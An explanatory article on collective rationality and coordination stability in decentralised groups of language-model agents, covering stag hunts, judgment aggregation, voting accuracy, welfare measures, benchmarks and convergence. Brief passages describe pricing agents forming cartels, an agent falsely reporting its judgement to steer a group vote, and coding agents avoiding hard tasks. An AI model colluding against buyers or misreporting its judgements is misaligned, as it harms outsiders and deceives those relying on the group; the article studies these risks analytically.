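# Collective rationality and coordination stability in decentralised groups of language-model agents

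## What a decentralised group of language-model agents is

A decentralised group of language-model agents is a set of AI agents that share a setting, such as a codebase, a budget or a market, and each decide for themselves what to do, with no agent or program assigning everyone's actions. Each agent runs on a large language model (LLM), a system that is trained on very large amounts of text and responds to text with more text, such as a sentence, computer code or a command. Such groups already write software. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, also describes experiments in which agents hunted for security flaws, queued for computing time and set prices against one another.

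The collective rationality of such a group is how far its joint judgements or choices meet a stated standard. Its coordination stability is whether a pattern of joint behaviour persists when something disturbs it, such as a member deviating from the pattern or a newcomer replacing a member.

### The agent and its parts

A language model by itself reads a text, writes a text and stops. It becomes an agent when engineers wrap it in ordinary program code that keeps calling it. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the result, an agentic LLM, as an LLM plus a harness. The harness assembles the text the model reads, runs any tools the model's reply calls for (a web search, a program, a file edit), keeps records, and returns the results to the model for the next round.

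*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) formally defines such an agent as having four parts: a language model that does the reasoning, a set of possible actions (in practice, tool calls with their settings), a memory, and a rule that maps the agent's history to its next action. The model reads the history, which begins with the task description, and selects an action. The environment returns an observation. The harness appends the action and the observation to the history, and the loop repeats.

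An agent's instructions are the standing text that tells it its role and task, and its context is everything the model can read at one moment. Context has a size limit and disappears when a session ends, so anything the agent will need later has to be saved in memory, which is often just a file. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes running sixteen copies of Claude, each in a loop of a few lines that started a new session whenever the last one ended. Every session began with no context, so Carlini told the agents to keep notes and progress files, and each new session spent a good deal of its time reading them.

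Two agents running on the same model can behave differently. According to Anthropic, agents differ only in their context, their scaffolding (also called the harness) and their model. Agents on the same model can therefore differ in their instructions, the messages and files they have read, their tools and permissions, and what they carry over in memory. If these are also the same, the agents will tend to act alike, though random sampling of the model's words adds a little variation. This similarity matters a good deal when thirty copies face the same decision.

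### With and without a central controller

In a decentralised group of language-model agents, each agent reads what it can of the shared situation and picks its own next step, with no agent in charge. Centralised systems, which put one agent in charge, are more common. In a centralised system, as *InconLens* (2026) describes it, an orchestrator splits the user's request into subtasks, assigns them to worker agents, monitors progress and decides whether to continue, change course or stop.

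Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has run its coding agents both ways. Lin recounts in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the company began with agents of equal status and one shared file. Each agent checked what the others were doing, claimed a task, and locked the file while it wrote, so that no two agents took the same task. But agents held locks too long or failed to release them, and twenty agents slowed to the throughput of two or three. The engineers then removed the locks and let a write fail if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more reliable, but the agents now avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes.

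So Cursor separated the roles. Planner agents explored the code and created tasks, worker agents each completed a task without consulting other workers, and a judge agent decided after each cycle whether to continue. Hundreds of workers could then push changes to the same code with few collisions. This is a company's account of its own product, with no side-by-side measurement, and the new arrangement changed several things at once. The arrangement was only partly centralised, since there were many planners, but they now made most of the decisions about who did what, which the workers had previously made among themselves.

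*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of dividing twenty programming subtasks among teams of one to five identical agents. In one condition the experimenters assigned the subtasks beforehand; in the other the agents claimed them while exchanging messages. The median team with assigned tasks finished 1.36 times as fast as a single agent, while the median self-organising team was slower than a single agent, at 0.88 times its speed. The self-organising team also failed 19 tests, compared with 4 for the team with assigned tasks, as agents overwrote each other's files or started on functions whose prerequisites did not exist yet. However, a slow agent delayed the others less in self-organising teams (a median of 1.42 seconds, compared with 2.64 with assigned tasks), because faster agents could pick up unfinished work.

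However, the assigned condition had no live coordinator. The comparison therefore favours the centralised side, because it leaves out the work of finding a good division of labour. The ranking also changes across a wider range of tasks. Kim and colleagues found that central coordination improved on a single agent by 80.8 per cent in financial analysis, that decentralised exchange improved web browsing by 9.2 per cent, and that every kind of group did worse than one agent at step-by-step planning in a game.

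All of these teams worked for one owner, but agents may also serve different people. Such a group often has no controller because no user has authority over another user's agent. *Worse Together* (2026) tests this case with three formations, in which users have separate goals but draw on one resource. A coordinator is a single agent that serves every user. In a silent team, each user has their own agent and the agents cannot communicate. A peer-to-peer team has the same arrangement, but its agents can communicate. Describing what happens in this setting requires stating what each agent stands to gain from each combination of choices, and game theory supplies the notation.

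### Choices, payoffs and equilibrium

In game theory, a game consists of players, the choices open to each, and a payoff for each player under every combination of choices. A payoff is a number that measures how good the outcome is for that player. An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player could get a higher payoff by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs.

In a coordination game, players do best when their choices match or fit together. The standard example is choosing which side of the road to drive on. Everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the right. Because both are equally safe, drivers can't use the payoffs to decide between them, and being better at driving doesn't help.

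In the stag hunt, the options also differ in value. Two hunters choose separately between stag, which they can catch only together, and hare, which either can catch alone. In each cell below, agent A's payoff comes first.

| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If both hunt stag, a hunter who switches drops from 4 to 3. If both hunt hare, a hunter who switches drops from 3 to 0. Neither wants to move in either case, so there are two stable outcomes, one of them plainly better for both. (There is a third equilibrium, in which each hunts stag with probability exactly 0.75, but the slightest shift in those odds gives both a reason to leave it.)

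The outcome depends on what each hunter expects of the other. Suppose A thinks that B will hunt stag with probability *p*. Hunting stag then brings A 4*p* on average, and hunting hare brings 3 whatever B does, so stag is the better choice only if *p* is above 0.75. A hunter who thinks its partner has a 70 per cent chance of hunting stag should hunt hare, and so should the partner if it reasons the same way. Game theorists call joint stag the payoff-dominant equilibrium. They call joint hare the risk-dominant one because hare is the better choice for a player who thinks its partner is equally likely to do either.

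A stag hunt that needs every player to choose stag gets harder to coordinate as the group grows. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) uses a version with ten LLM agents, in which hare is worth 12 and stag is worth 20, but only if all ten choose it. An agent should therefore hunt stag if it thinks the chance that all nine others will do so is above 12/20, or 0.6. If the nine decide independently and are equally reliable, each must be about 94.5 per cent likely to choose stag for the joint probability to reach 0.6. If each is only 90 per cent likely to, the joint probability is about 0.39, and the agent should hunt hare. When all ten settle on hare, each is making its best reply to the others, even though all would do better if they all hunted stag, so whether the group has failed to be rational depends on the standard used.

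Instructions can move an agent across such a threshold. In a stag-hunt test, *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates* (2025) adds the line "You are risk averse" to the model's prompt to encourage it to choose hare. The arithmetic of beliefs is a standard of comparison here and may not describe what happens inside the model. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) cautions that the classical theories of the stag hunt do not establish that LLM agents form and revise beliefs as those theories assume.

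Changing one payoff in the table turns the stag hunt into a social dilemma, in which each agent gains by defecting but all are worse off if all defect. If a hunter who goes for hare while the partner hunts stag gets 5 instead of 3, hare is the better choice whatever the partner does (5 against 4 if the partner hunts stag, 3 against 0 if the partner hunts hare). Both therefore hunt hare and get 3, though both would have got 4 by hunting stag. Enough confidence in the partner solves the stag hunt but not the dilemma, because an agent that is certain its partner will cooperate still gains by defecting. Something else has to change, such as the payoffs or the prospect of meeting again.

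### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts group failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate and how far the agents' goals agree.

Miscoordination is failure among agents that have identical goals, such as members of a team that wins or loses together. Two agents that both want a prize only one can win are rivals, because their goals are only symmetrical. In the report's driving example, researchers trained one GPT-3.5 model on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left, then put the two on the same road. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The experiment shows that two agents can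 each follow a sound rule and still fail to coordinate. It does not show how often such failures happen, because the researchers deliberately gave the models conflicting rules and the models are now several generations old.

Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" broadly, to mean any outcome among agents with partly different goals where at least one agent could do better without any other doing worse. Joint hare in the altered game above is conflict in this sense. Their everyday example is an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. This serves the user well, but if every assistant does it, nobody can get a table.

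These two types are hard to separate in the ordinary stag hunt. Both hunters most prefer to hunt the stag together, but if their choices differ, each would rather be the one hunting the hare. Their goals overlap only partly, and the report allows for miscoordination in such cases as long as the common interest is large.

Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, usually secret and harmful to someone outside the group, as when the pricing agents of rival shops keep prices high. A measure of how well the agents work together would count collusion as a success.

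Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as models get better at communicating and at reasoning about others. They don't expect the same of conflict and collusion, which stem from the agents' goals and may get worse as agents become more capable. After its 2026 experiments, Anthropic is less confident that even miscoordination will fade, and concludes that making individual agents more intelligent or better aligned does not by itself produce coordination.

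### Why a test of one agent may not predict the group

Developers mostly test agents alone, on inputs the tester writes. In a group, many of an agent's inputs come from other agents. One agent's message, file or purchase enters the history that the next agent reads, affects what that agent does, and comes back to the first in altered form. The group can therefore put its members in situations that no tester thought to set up. For example, an agent with a slight tendency to agree with the previous speaker has nobody to agree with when tested alone, so the tendency never shows. In a group of ten such agents, the first answer gets repeated until it looks like a consensus.

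The sixteen agents in Carlini's compiler team made good progress while there were hundreds of separate tests to pass, since each could work on a different one. When they moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, a single large task, every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes. Testing each agent alone on that bug would not have revealed the problem, because each could fix it.

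A group of agents can fail even when its members don't interact. Kim and colleagues found that errors multiplied 17.2-fold in groups whose agents worked in isolation and had their outputs merged without a check, compared with 4.4-fold where a coordinator reviewed the work first. A poor group result therefore doesn't prove that the members misled one another. Showing that requires comparing the group's result with the combined results of its members working alone.

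## What it means for a group to be rational

To compare a group with its members working alone, we need a standard for scoring both. The three in common use are consistency (whether a group's judgements and preferences fit together), accuracy (whether its judgements are true), and welfare (how good its choices are for those they affect). A group can do well on one and badly on the others, so calling a group of agents rational means little unless we say which standard we are using.

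### Consistency

Preferences are inconsistent if they run in a circle, as when someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Majority voting can produce a circle even when every voter's own preferences are in order. Suppose three coding agents must deal with a faulty function and rank their options like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1** | patch | rewrite | revert |
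| **Agent 2** | rewrite | revert | patch |
| **Agent 3** | revert | patch | rewrite |

Agents 1 and 3 prefer patching to rewriting, agents 1 and 2 prefer rewriting to reverting, and agents 2 and 3 prefer reverting to patching. Each option therefore loses to one of the others by two votes to one, so the group has no favourite and its preferences form a Condorcet cycle.

If the group votes on two options at a time and keeps the winner, the option that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the result. Patching beats rewriting and then loses to reverting, but if the agents first vote between rewriting and reverting, rewriting wins and then loses to patching. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this problem extends beyond majority voting. With three or more options, no rule based on members' rankings can guarantee a consistent group ranking while also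 respecting unanimous preferences, ranking any two options only by how members rank those two, and giving no member the power to dictate the ranking.

Judgements can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose a team ships a change if, and only if, the new code has tests of its own ("tests exist") and the project's whole test suite passes ("tests pass"). Three agents inspect the change and disagree:

| | Tests exist | Tests pass | Ship |
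|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1** | yes | yes | yes |
| **Agent 2** | yes | no | no |
| **Agent 3** | no | yes | no |
| **Majority** | yes | yes | no |

Each agent applies the rule correctly to its own findings. Yet by majority vote, the team concludes that the tests exist, that they pass, and that it should not ship, which contradicts its own rule. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts, where three judges may find by majority vote that a contract was valid, that the defendant breached it, and that the defendant isn't liable. With three premises, the vote against the conclusion can even be unanimous. In List and Pettit's example of workers deciding whether to give up a pay rise for a safety device, a majority accepts each reason for doing so, but every worker votes against it.

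A group in this position can vote on the premises and deduce the conclusion, in which case it ships, or vote on the conclusion alone, in which case it doesn't. List and Pettit asked whether some cleverer voting rule would avoid the choice, and proved that none does if it has to meet three conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every combination of individual judgements, provided each member's own judgements are rational.
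- Anonymity: swapping members' judgements around makes no difference to the result, so no member counts for more than another.
- Systematicity: the group's verdict on a proposition depends only on members' verdicts on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

The theorem is that no rule meeting these conditions always produces group judgements that are complete (the group accepts each proposition or its negation), consistent (it never accepts both) and deductively closed (it accepts whatever follows from what it accepts). This holds for any group of two or more members judging two separate propositions, their conjunction and the negation of that conjunction.

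The table above proves the result for three agents. Two agents accept "tests exist", two accept "tests pass", and two accept "don't ship". Anonymity and systematicity together require the group to treat equally supported propositions the same way, so it must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it rejects all three, completeness requires it to accept "ship", which implies "tests exist", a proposition it has rejected. Universal domain means the example can't be excluded as unusual.

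The dilemma arises only when the propositions are logically linked, because majority votes on logically independent propositions can't contradict one another. *Propositionwise judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2009) identifies which sets of propositions allow consistent group judgements under various further requirements, such as that no member has a veto.

### Ways out of the dilemma

A group that wants consistent judgements has to give up one of the conditions or accept fewer judgements. List and Pettit consider four workable ways to do this.

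Giving up anonymity means letting one member decide, so the group is as consistent as that member. A system with an orchestrator in charge gives up anonymity in this way, whether or not its designers intended to.

Giving up systematicity means treating some propositions as premises, voting only on those, and deducing the rest. This works if members agree on which propositions are the premises, but they may not. One agent may reason from "the tests pass" to "we should ship the change", while another, sure that the change is unsafe, concludes that the tests must be missing something.

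Relaxing universal domain means relying on members to disagree in an orderly way. If an odd number of members can be lined up so that, on every proposition, those who say yes are all at one end and those who say no are all at the other, the majority always agrees with the middle member. That member's judgements are consistent, so the majority's are too. The three agents above can't be lined up this way, because each disagrees with the other two on one of the three propositions and would have to be at an end, but only two of them can be.

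Lastly, a group can give up completeness by accepting only what a large majority supports. With *k* propositions to vote on (counting a proposition and its negation as one), each needs the support of more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the members. Fewer than one member in *k* then dissents from each accepted proposition, so at least one member accepts all of them, and they can't conflict. With three propositions the threshold is more than two thirds, which in a group of three means everyone. Our agents would accept nothing, so they would neither ship the change nor reject it.

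### Whether a group can be a rational agent

Groups also make linked judgements at different times. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending, and its earlier votes bear on the answer even if no member remembers them. List and Pettit argue that a group devoted to a purpose over time has to keep such judgements consistent, which it can do only by being less responsive to its members' votes. They call this collectivising reason. A group of coding agents faces the same problem more acutely if each session starts with an empty context and only the written record preserves earlier decisions.

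Pettit's own theory goes further and holds that a set of individuals becomes an agent when it undertakes to reason as a group. Defenders of group agency often use a practical test: something is an agent if treating it as one better explains and predicts what it does. The team that votes on premises seems to pass this test. It ships although most of its members think it shouldn't, and an observer can predict this better from the premises the team has accepted than from its members' opinions about shipping.

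*Must Group Agents Be Rational?* (2012), a critical notice of the book in which List and Pettit set out their theory of group agency, takes its title from the disputed question. One objection is that members can defeat the procedure by voting dishonestly. Agent 2 opposes shipping because it believes that the tests exist but fail. If it votes honestly on the premises, the team ships. If it falsely votes that the tests don't exist, that premise loses two to one and the team doesn't ship. Where members vote like this, their own beliefs and aims explain the outcome better than any reasoning by the group, and the practical test counts against group agency. How much this matters for language-model agents depends on whether they misreport their judgements to get the result they prefer, which the proof doesn't establish.

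Other critics think the account is circular. It says that a collection of individuals becomes an agent by deciding to reason together, but it seems that only an agent can decide. This objection is weaker for software, because an engineer can install the voting procedure from outside. Another objection is that the theory neglects the members' perspective. Some member has to carry out the group's decision, and Pettit needs to explain why it is rational for agent 2 to release code it believes is broken.

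Engineers can use the theorem without settling whether a group has a mind of its own, because the theorem applies to any set of judgements that a group must act on together. The answer does affect whether the inconsistency is a failing in the group itself or only an inconvenience for whoever relies on the group.

### Accuracy

Accuracy is how often a group is right, so it applies only to questions with a right answer. The classic result is the Condorcet jury theorem, which assumes that a question has two possible answers, that every member has the same probability *p* of choosing the right one, and that members' errors are independent, so one member's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If *p* is between 0.5 and 1, a majority vote in a group of three or more (with an odd number of members, to avoid ties) is right more often than a single member, and its accuracy approaches 1 as the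 group grows.

Take five agents that are each right 70 per cent of the time. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

With eleven agents the figure is about 0.92. When each agent's probability of being right is below 0.5, adding agents makes the majority less accurate. If five agents are each right 40 per cent of the time, their majority is right only 32 per cent of the time.

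The majority's advantage over a single agent depends mostly on the agents making errors independently. If all five make identical errors, the majority's accuracy is 0.7, the same as one agent's. Suppose instead that the agents give identical answers on half of all questions and answer independently on the rest. The majority of five is then right about 0.77 of the time, and adding more agents could raise this to at most 0.85, which is only slightly better than five fully independent agents.

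Copies of one model can share errors even when they don't communicate, because the same questions are hard for all of them. Suppose a model has a 90 per cent chance of answering correctly on three quarters of the questions and a 10 per cent chance on the rest. Its average accuracy is 0.7. A majority vote among five copies is nearly always right on the easy questions and nearly always wrong on the hard ones, so overall accuracy is about 0.75, and adding more copies barely improves it.

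Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making*, measured how much voting improves accuracy. They had ten copies of the same model independently rank the answers to multiple-choice exam questions, combined the rankings under different voting rules, and compared the results with the ballot of one copy picked at random. One rule was plurality voting, in which the answer with the most first places wins. On a general-knowledge test with four options per question, its gains ranged from 0.1 percentage points for one of the larger open models to 6.9 for GPT-4, which rose from 75.6 to 82.5 per cent. Three voters were usually enough for most of the gain.

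The GPT-4 gain may overstate the benefit of using a group. A single copy of GPT-4 also did much better when it was asked to score each option instead of ranking them, so voting may have partly compensated for the awkwardness of asking for a ranking.

Zhao and colleagues also let one copy see all the ballots and decide alone. With GPT-4 this did about as well as voting (82.1 per cent), but a smaller model, GLM-4-9B, fell from 61.7 to 54.3 per cent, below the score of a single copy that had seen no ballots. One of the Qwen models dropped from 69.7 to 39.5 per cent when it was shown random ballots. Voting was more robust, and most rules held up until about four of the ten voters were answering at random.

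The same work reviews how 52 multi-agent systems published in 2023 and 2024 reached decisions. By its classification, 23 let one agent decide (or, in one case, a small group of agents), 13 used plurality voting or a stricter version such as unanimity, and one maximised an externally set score. The other 15 had no group decision to make or didn't specify a rule. Current systems may differ, but the 13 that used voting counted only each agent's first choice, so they drew on little of voting theory.

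Plurality voting ignores lower choices, so it can pick an option that most voters rank below another. Suppose seven agents vote on options A, B and C. Three rank them A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, B, A. A wins under plurality with three first places, although B would beat A by four votes to three and C by five to two. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, however, more elaborate rules seldom did much better than plurality at picking the right answer. They were better at ruling out the worst answers, which matters if the group is drawing up a shortlist.

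A group can also choose between ways of resolving the discursive dilemma by comparing their accuracy. Suppose three agents judge "tests exist" and "tests pass" independently and are right 70 per cent of the time on each. If both statements are true, the team correctly ships 61 per cent of the time when it votes on the premises and 49 per cent when it votes on the conclusion. If only one is true, it correctly holds back 83 per cent of the time when it votes on the premises and 89 per cent when it votes on the conclusion. A team that would suffer badly from a faulty release should therefore vote on the conclusion, but that choice depends on how harmful each kind of error would be, as well as on accuracy.

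### Welfare

The weakest welfare standard is Pareto efficiency. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no change could make one party better off without making another worse off. In the stag hunt, it is inefficient for both hunters to hunt hare, because both would do better if they hunted stag together. A Pareto efficient outcome can still be very unequal. If two agents share ten hours of computing time and each wants as much as possible, every division that uses all ten hours is Pareto efficient, including ten for one and none for the other.

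The loss can be measured by the group's share of the optimum, which is the value the group achieves divided by the best value achievable in that task. Two hunters who settle on hare get 3 each, or 6 in total, when they could have had 8, so their share of the optimum is 0.75. The measure is based on the group's behaviour and requires no assumptions about how the agents decide. The best achievable value is easy to find in a small game but can be impossible to find in a large codebase.

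Economists and computer scientists often use the price of anarchy instead. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (Shilov, He and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest achievable total cost. A value of 1 means that self-interested choices add nothing to the total cost, and higher values are worse.

Suppose ten agents each have one job to run. A slow machine finishes each job in 12 minutes, however many jobs it has, and a fast one takes as many minutes as it has jobs. If all ten use the fast machine, each waits 10 minutes, and an agent that switched to the slow one would wait 12. This is the only equilibrium, with a total wait of 100 minutes. The best arrangement puts six jobs on the fast machine and four on the slow one, for a total of 84 minutes. The price of anarchy is 100/84, or about 1.19.

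That figure applies to the ten agents only if they reach the equilibrium. If they all expect the fast machine to be crowded and choose the slow one, the total is 120 minutes, or 1.43 times the minimum. Any one of them could have switched and finished in a minute. Agents can also do better than the equilibrium, for instance if four of them voluntarily use the slow machine.

Language-model agents may well miss an equilibrium in either direction. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, had copies of the same model play games with a known equilibrium, such as auctions and one-off social dilemmas. Most models played further from the equilibrium than people did. The models dated from 2022 to 2024, and newer ones may come closer, but calculating a theoretical price of anarchy can't replace observing what a group does.

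The price of anarchy also depends on when we start counting waiting time. If each of the ten agents had already waited 100 minutes before choosing a machine, their choice would be the same, but the ratio would fall from 1.19 to 1.01 (1,100 divided by 1,084) if we counted those minutes. Shilov and colleagues object to this, and propose measuring how far each party's cost falls below the cost at which it would give up and leave. Earlier waits then cancel out, because they add equally to both costs.

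### Whose welfare

Adding up costs or savings assumes that a minute, or a point, means the same for everyone. Shilov and colleagues show that the proper way to combine savings depends on whether the parties' savings have a common unit. If they don't, the only admissible method is to multiply them, with weights if some parties matter more. If they do, as with money, a planner may add the savings, multiply them, or look only at whoever saves least, depending on how much the planner dislikes inequality.

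The way individual gains are combined can change which plan counts as better. Suppose one plan saves two users 9 hours and 1 hour, and another saves them 4 hours each. The first plan is better by the sum of the savings (10 against 8), but the second is better by their product (16 against 9) and by the smaller saving (4 against 1). A developer who reports that a group of agents reached 95 per cent of the optimum has chosen such a measure, perhaps without noticing.

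It also matters whose gains are included in the sum. Suppose two pricing agents sell an item that costs 4 to supply. Five buyers would pay up to 10 for it and another five up to 6. If the agents compete and the price settles at 5, all ten buyers buy, the sellers make 10 in total, and the buyers gain 30. If the agents form a cartel and charge 10, only the five buyers willing to pay that much buy, so the sellers make 30 and the buyers gain nothing.

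| | Sellers' profit | Buyers' gain | Share of the sellers' optimum | Share of everyone's optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Competition** | 10 | 30 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| **Cartel** | 30 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Judged by its members' profits the cartel is perfectly rational, and its judgements about costs and demand can be both consistent and accurate. It fails only when the buyers count. (Whether pricing agents form cartels without instructions to do so is a matter for repeated play.)

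A group can just as easily be consistent but inaccurate. If five copies of a model all conclude, for the same mistaken reason, that a piece of code is secure, the group has no cycle and no discursive dilemma, and every voting rule that respects unanimity returns the same wrong answer. A group can also become unanimous through discussion if its members repeat the facts they all know and never mention those that only one of them knows. Unanimity is therefore weak evidence of accuracy unless the members could have disagreed.

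### How one benchmark scores collective rationality

*Rationality Check!* is an attempt to measure many kinds of rationality in language models with a single set of tests. Its section on collective rationality has one part on welfare and one on accuracy.

For welfare, pairs of agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma (the standard two-player social dilemma) with no fixed end, and three coordination games. Zhou and colleagues score the results by efficiency:

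efficiency = (actual payoff − minimum payoff) / (maximum payoff − minimum payoff)

Efficiency resembles the share of the optimum, except that the lowest possible payoff is first subtracted from both the group's payoff and the optimum. In the benchmark's stag hunt, two agents that both hunt stag get 10 each, two that both hunt hare get 5 each, and the lowest payoff is 1, for hunting stag alone. Settling on hare gives a share of the optimum of 0.5 but an efficiency of (5 − 1)/(10 − 1), or 0.44.

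Almost all the models scored higher than people in these games. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because models vary less and keep to stable strategies. In the minimum-effort game, where everyone's payoff depends on the lowest effort any player makes, the models consistently chose effort levels with high payoffs.

The models did worse at the battle of the sexes, a game in which two players must make the same choice but prefer different ones. Matching on one option gives one player 10 points and the other 7, matching on the other option reverses this, and failing to match gives both nothing. A pair can share the gains by taking turns, but most models failed to do so. Two copies of a model that reason alike will match easily when both prefer the same option, but they will fail every time if each insists on its own favourite. The average score is a poor measure of fairness, however, because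 a pair that takes turns and a pair in which one player always gives way both average 8.5 points per player per round.

Zhou and colleagues reward cooperation in the benchmark's collective section but penalise it in the separate game-theory section. In the latter, they score agents in one-off and fixed-length prisoner's dilemmas by how often they defect, because constant defection is the equilibrium. Two copies of a model that always cooperates would score zero on these dilemmas and do well on the repeated one in the collective section. Both scores have a basis in theory, since cooperation can be an equilibrium when the game has no known end. But most models came out as less rational than people in the game-theory section and more rational than people in the collective section, and the same habit of cooperating could explain part of both results.

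In the accuracy tests, groups of agents answered general-knowledge questions, and also debated multiple-choice and mathematics problems and revised their answers. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did considerably better than people, and smaller models did worse. On the five general-knowledge questions, most models gave the right answer whatever character they were prompted to play, while people's answers varied widely. Working as a group can't improve accuracy when every member already knows the answer, so this result shows what the models know individually but leaves open whether they are more accurate together.

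Zhou and colleagues conclude that language models have very high collective rationality, but the evidence supports only the narrower claim that models of that period did well with partners in most of these small games. The scores they report for later reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, cover only individual tests from cognitive science.

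## What it means for coordination to be stable

Coordination is stable if a pattern of joint behaviour lasts. The pattern might be a division of tasks, a shared answer, a price or a set of teams. "Lasts" can mean at least five things, and a group may be stable in one sense but not in another.

| Sense of "stable" | Test |
|---|---|
| No agent gains by deviating | Hold the other agents' choices fixed and compare one agent's payoff with what each alternative would bring it |
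| The pattern returns after a small disturbance | Change one message or choice, once, and measure how far the group then is from its earlier pattern |
| The pattern survives random error | Let agents make occasional mistakes and count the rounds until the pattern breaks down |
| The pattern survives a change of members, model or group size | Make the change in a running group and see whether the pattern continues |
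| The group adjusts when circumstances change | Change the task so that a different pattern is best, and time how long the group takes to reach it |

### No agent gains by deviating

A pattern of behaviour is an equilibrium if no agent can do better by changing its own action while the others keep theirs. In the stag hunt, it is an equilibrium for both hunters to hunt hare, even though switching to stag together would raise each hunter's payoff by 1.

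The same test applies when agents choose whom to work with. Suppose every agent belongs to exactly one team, which may consist of that agent alone. The division into teams is Nash-stable if no agent would rather join another team or work alone. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) models such teams with a simple payoff formula. The formula scores a team on each skill by the member who is best at it, subtracts a coordination penalty that grows faster than the team's size, and divides the remainder equally among the members.

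Under this formula there may be no stable division at all. Take two agents and a single skill, at which A scores 0.4 and B scores 1. After coordination costs, their payoffs are:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **Working alone** | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| **Working together** | 0.32 | 0.32 |

If A and B work alone, A gains by joining B. If they work together, B gains by leaving, because A takes half the value but adds no skill that B lacks. These are the only two divisions, so A would keep joining and B would keep leaving.

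One way to end the chase is to require B's consent. Under individual stability, a weaker standard, a move counts only if it makes nobody in the receiving team worse off, so working alone is stable. Another way is to ignore gains below a tolerance, ε. With ε at 0.15, A's gain of about 0.07 is too small to count, so working alone is stable within the tolerance. Guo and colleagues estimated ε at about 0.15 for GPT-4, whose choices became unreliable when two options differed in value by less than that. But an agent that can't tell two close options apart may still move by mistake, so teams that are stable within a tolerance can keep changing.

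In the experiments, six agents formed teams to answer questions. Two ran on GPT-4, two on Claude 3 Opus and two on Llama 3 70B. In each round one agent could change teams, and an episode ended when nobody wanted to move or after thirty rounds. There were 2,400 episodes, 400 under each of six conditions. When agents were asked only which team they preferred, 41.8 per cent of episodes ended in a stable division. Asking them to reason step by step raised this to 58.4 per cent. Asking them to work through each team's skills, gaps, likely performance and coordination costs raised it to 73.2 per cent. Random teams counted as stable 28.3 per cent of the time.

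These models date from 2024, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. The measure also has a problem. Guo and colleagues counted a division as stable if the agents, asked three times about each possible move, mostly said they would stay. By the study's own formula and skill scores, an agent gets between 0.51 and 0.57 alone, at most 0.19 in a pair, and even less in a larger team. The only division in which nobody gains by leaving is therefore six agents working alone, yet the average team had about two members.

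The experiments therefore show how often agents said they were content, not whether they could have gained by moving. Agents gave the same answer when asked again 64 per cent of the time with the plain prompt and 86 per cent with the most detailed one, and the share of stable episodes rose almost in step with this consistency. A better test would calculate the payoffs directly or, where there is no formula for them, rerun the task with one agent's choice changed.

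### The pattern returns after a small disturbance

Some equilibria do not survive even a small disturbance, such as the one in the stag hunt where both hunters choose at random. Testing whether a group recovers therefore requires disturbing it and observing what happens.

Suppose two agents hold different estimates of a cost, and in every round both move towards their average, so that the gap shrinks to 0.8 of its previous size. After three rounds 0.8³, or about half, of the gap remains. In general, if a disagreement is multiplied by λ each round, with λ between 0 and 1, it halves in

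ln 2 / (−ln λ) rounds.

For λ = 0.8, the disagreement halves in 3.1 rounds and falls below 5 per cent of its original size by round 14. For λ = 0.95, halving takes 13.5 rounds and reaching 5 per cent takes 59. At λ = 1 the disagreement never shrinks, and above 1 it grows.

Real discussions don't follow such a simple rule, because how far an agent moves depends on what the others say. Khan and Dey (2026), in *Certifying Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent Systems via Koopman Spectral Analysis*, propose estimating λ from records of past discussions. They use the Koopman operator, a mathematical device that tracks measurements of the agents' positions (such as the gap between two agents, or the square of that gap) in place of the positions themselves. The rule that turns each measurement into its next-round value is linear, however complicated the discussion, because the next value of a sum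 of two measurements is the sum of their next values. An exact description would need infinitely many measurements, so the method makes do with a finite list:

1. Convert each agent's position in each round into numbers and subtract the group's average, so that only disagreement remains.
2. Calculate a fixed list of measurements of that disagreement.
3. Using pairs of consecutive rounds, find the matrix that best predicts the next round's measurements from the current ones.
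4. Calculate the matrix's eigenvalues. Each is the factor by which one pattern of disagreement is multiplied per round, and the largest one below 1 belongs to the disagreement that takes longest to fade.

The slowest factor gives a deadline by which the group should have agreed. Khan and Dey tested this on 24 simulated groups of 8 to 32 agents. They fitted the matrix to 12 runs of each group and checked the deadline against 20 new ones. In 23 of the 24 groups, the average run reached agreement before the deadline, usually in about half the time.

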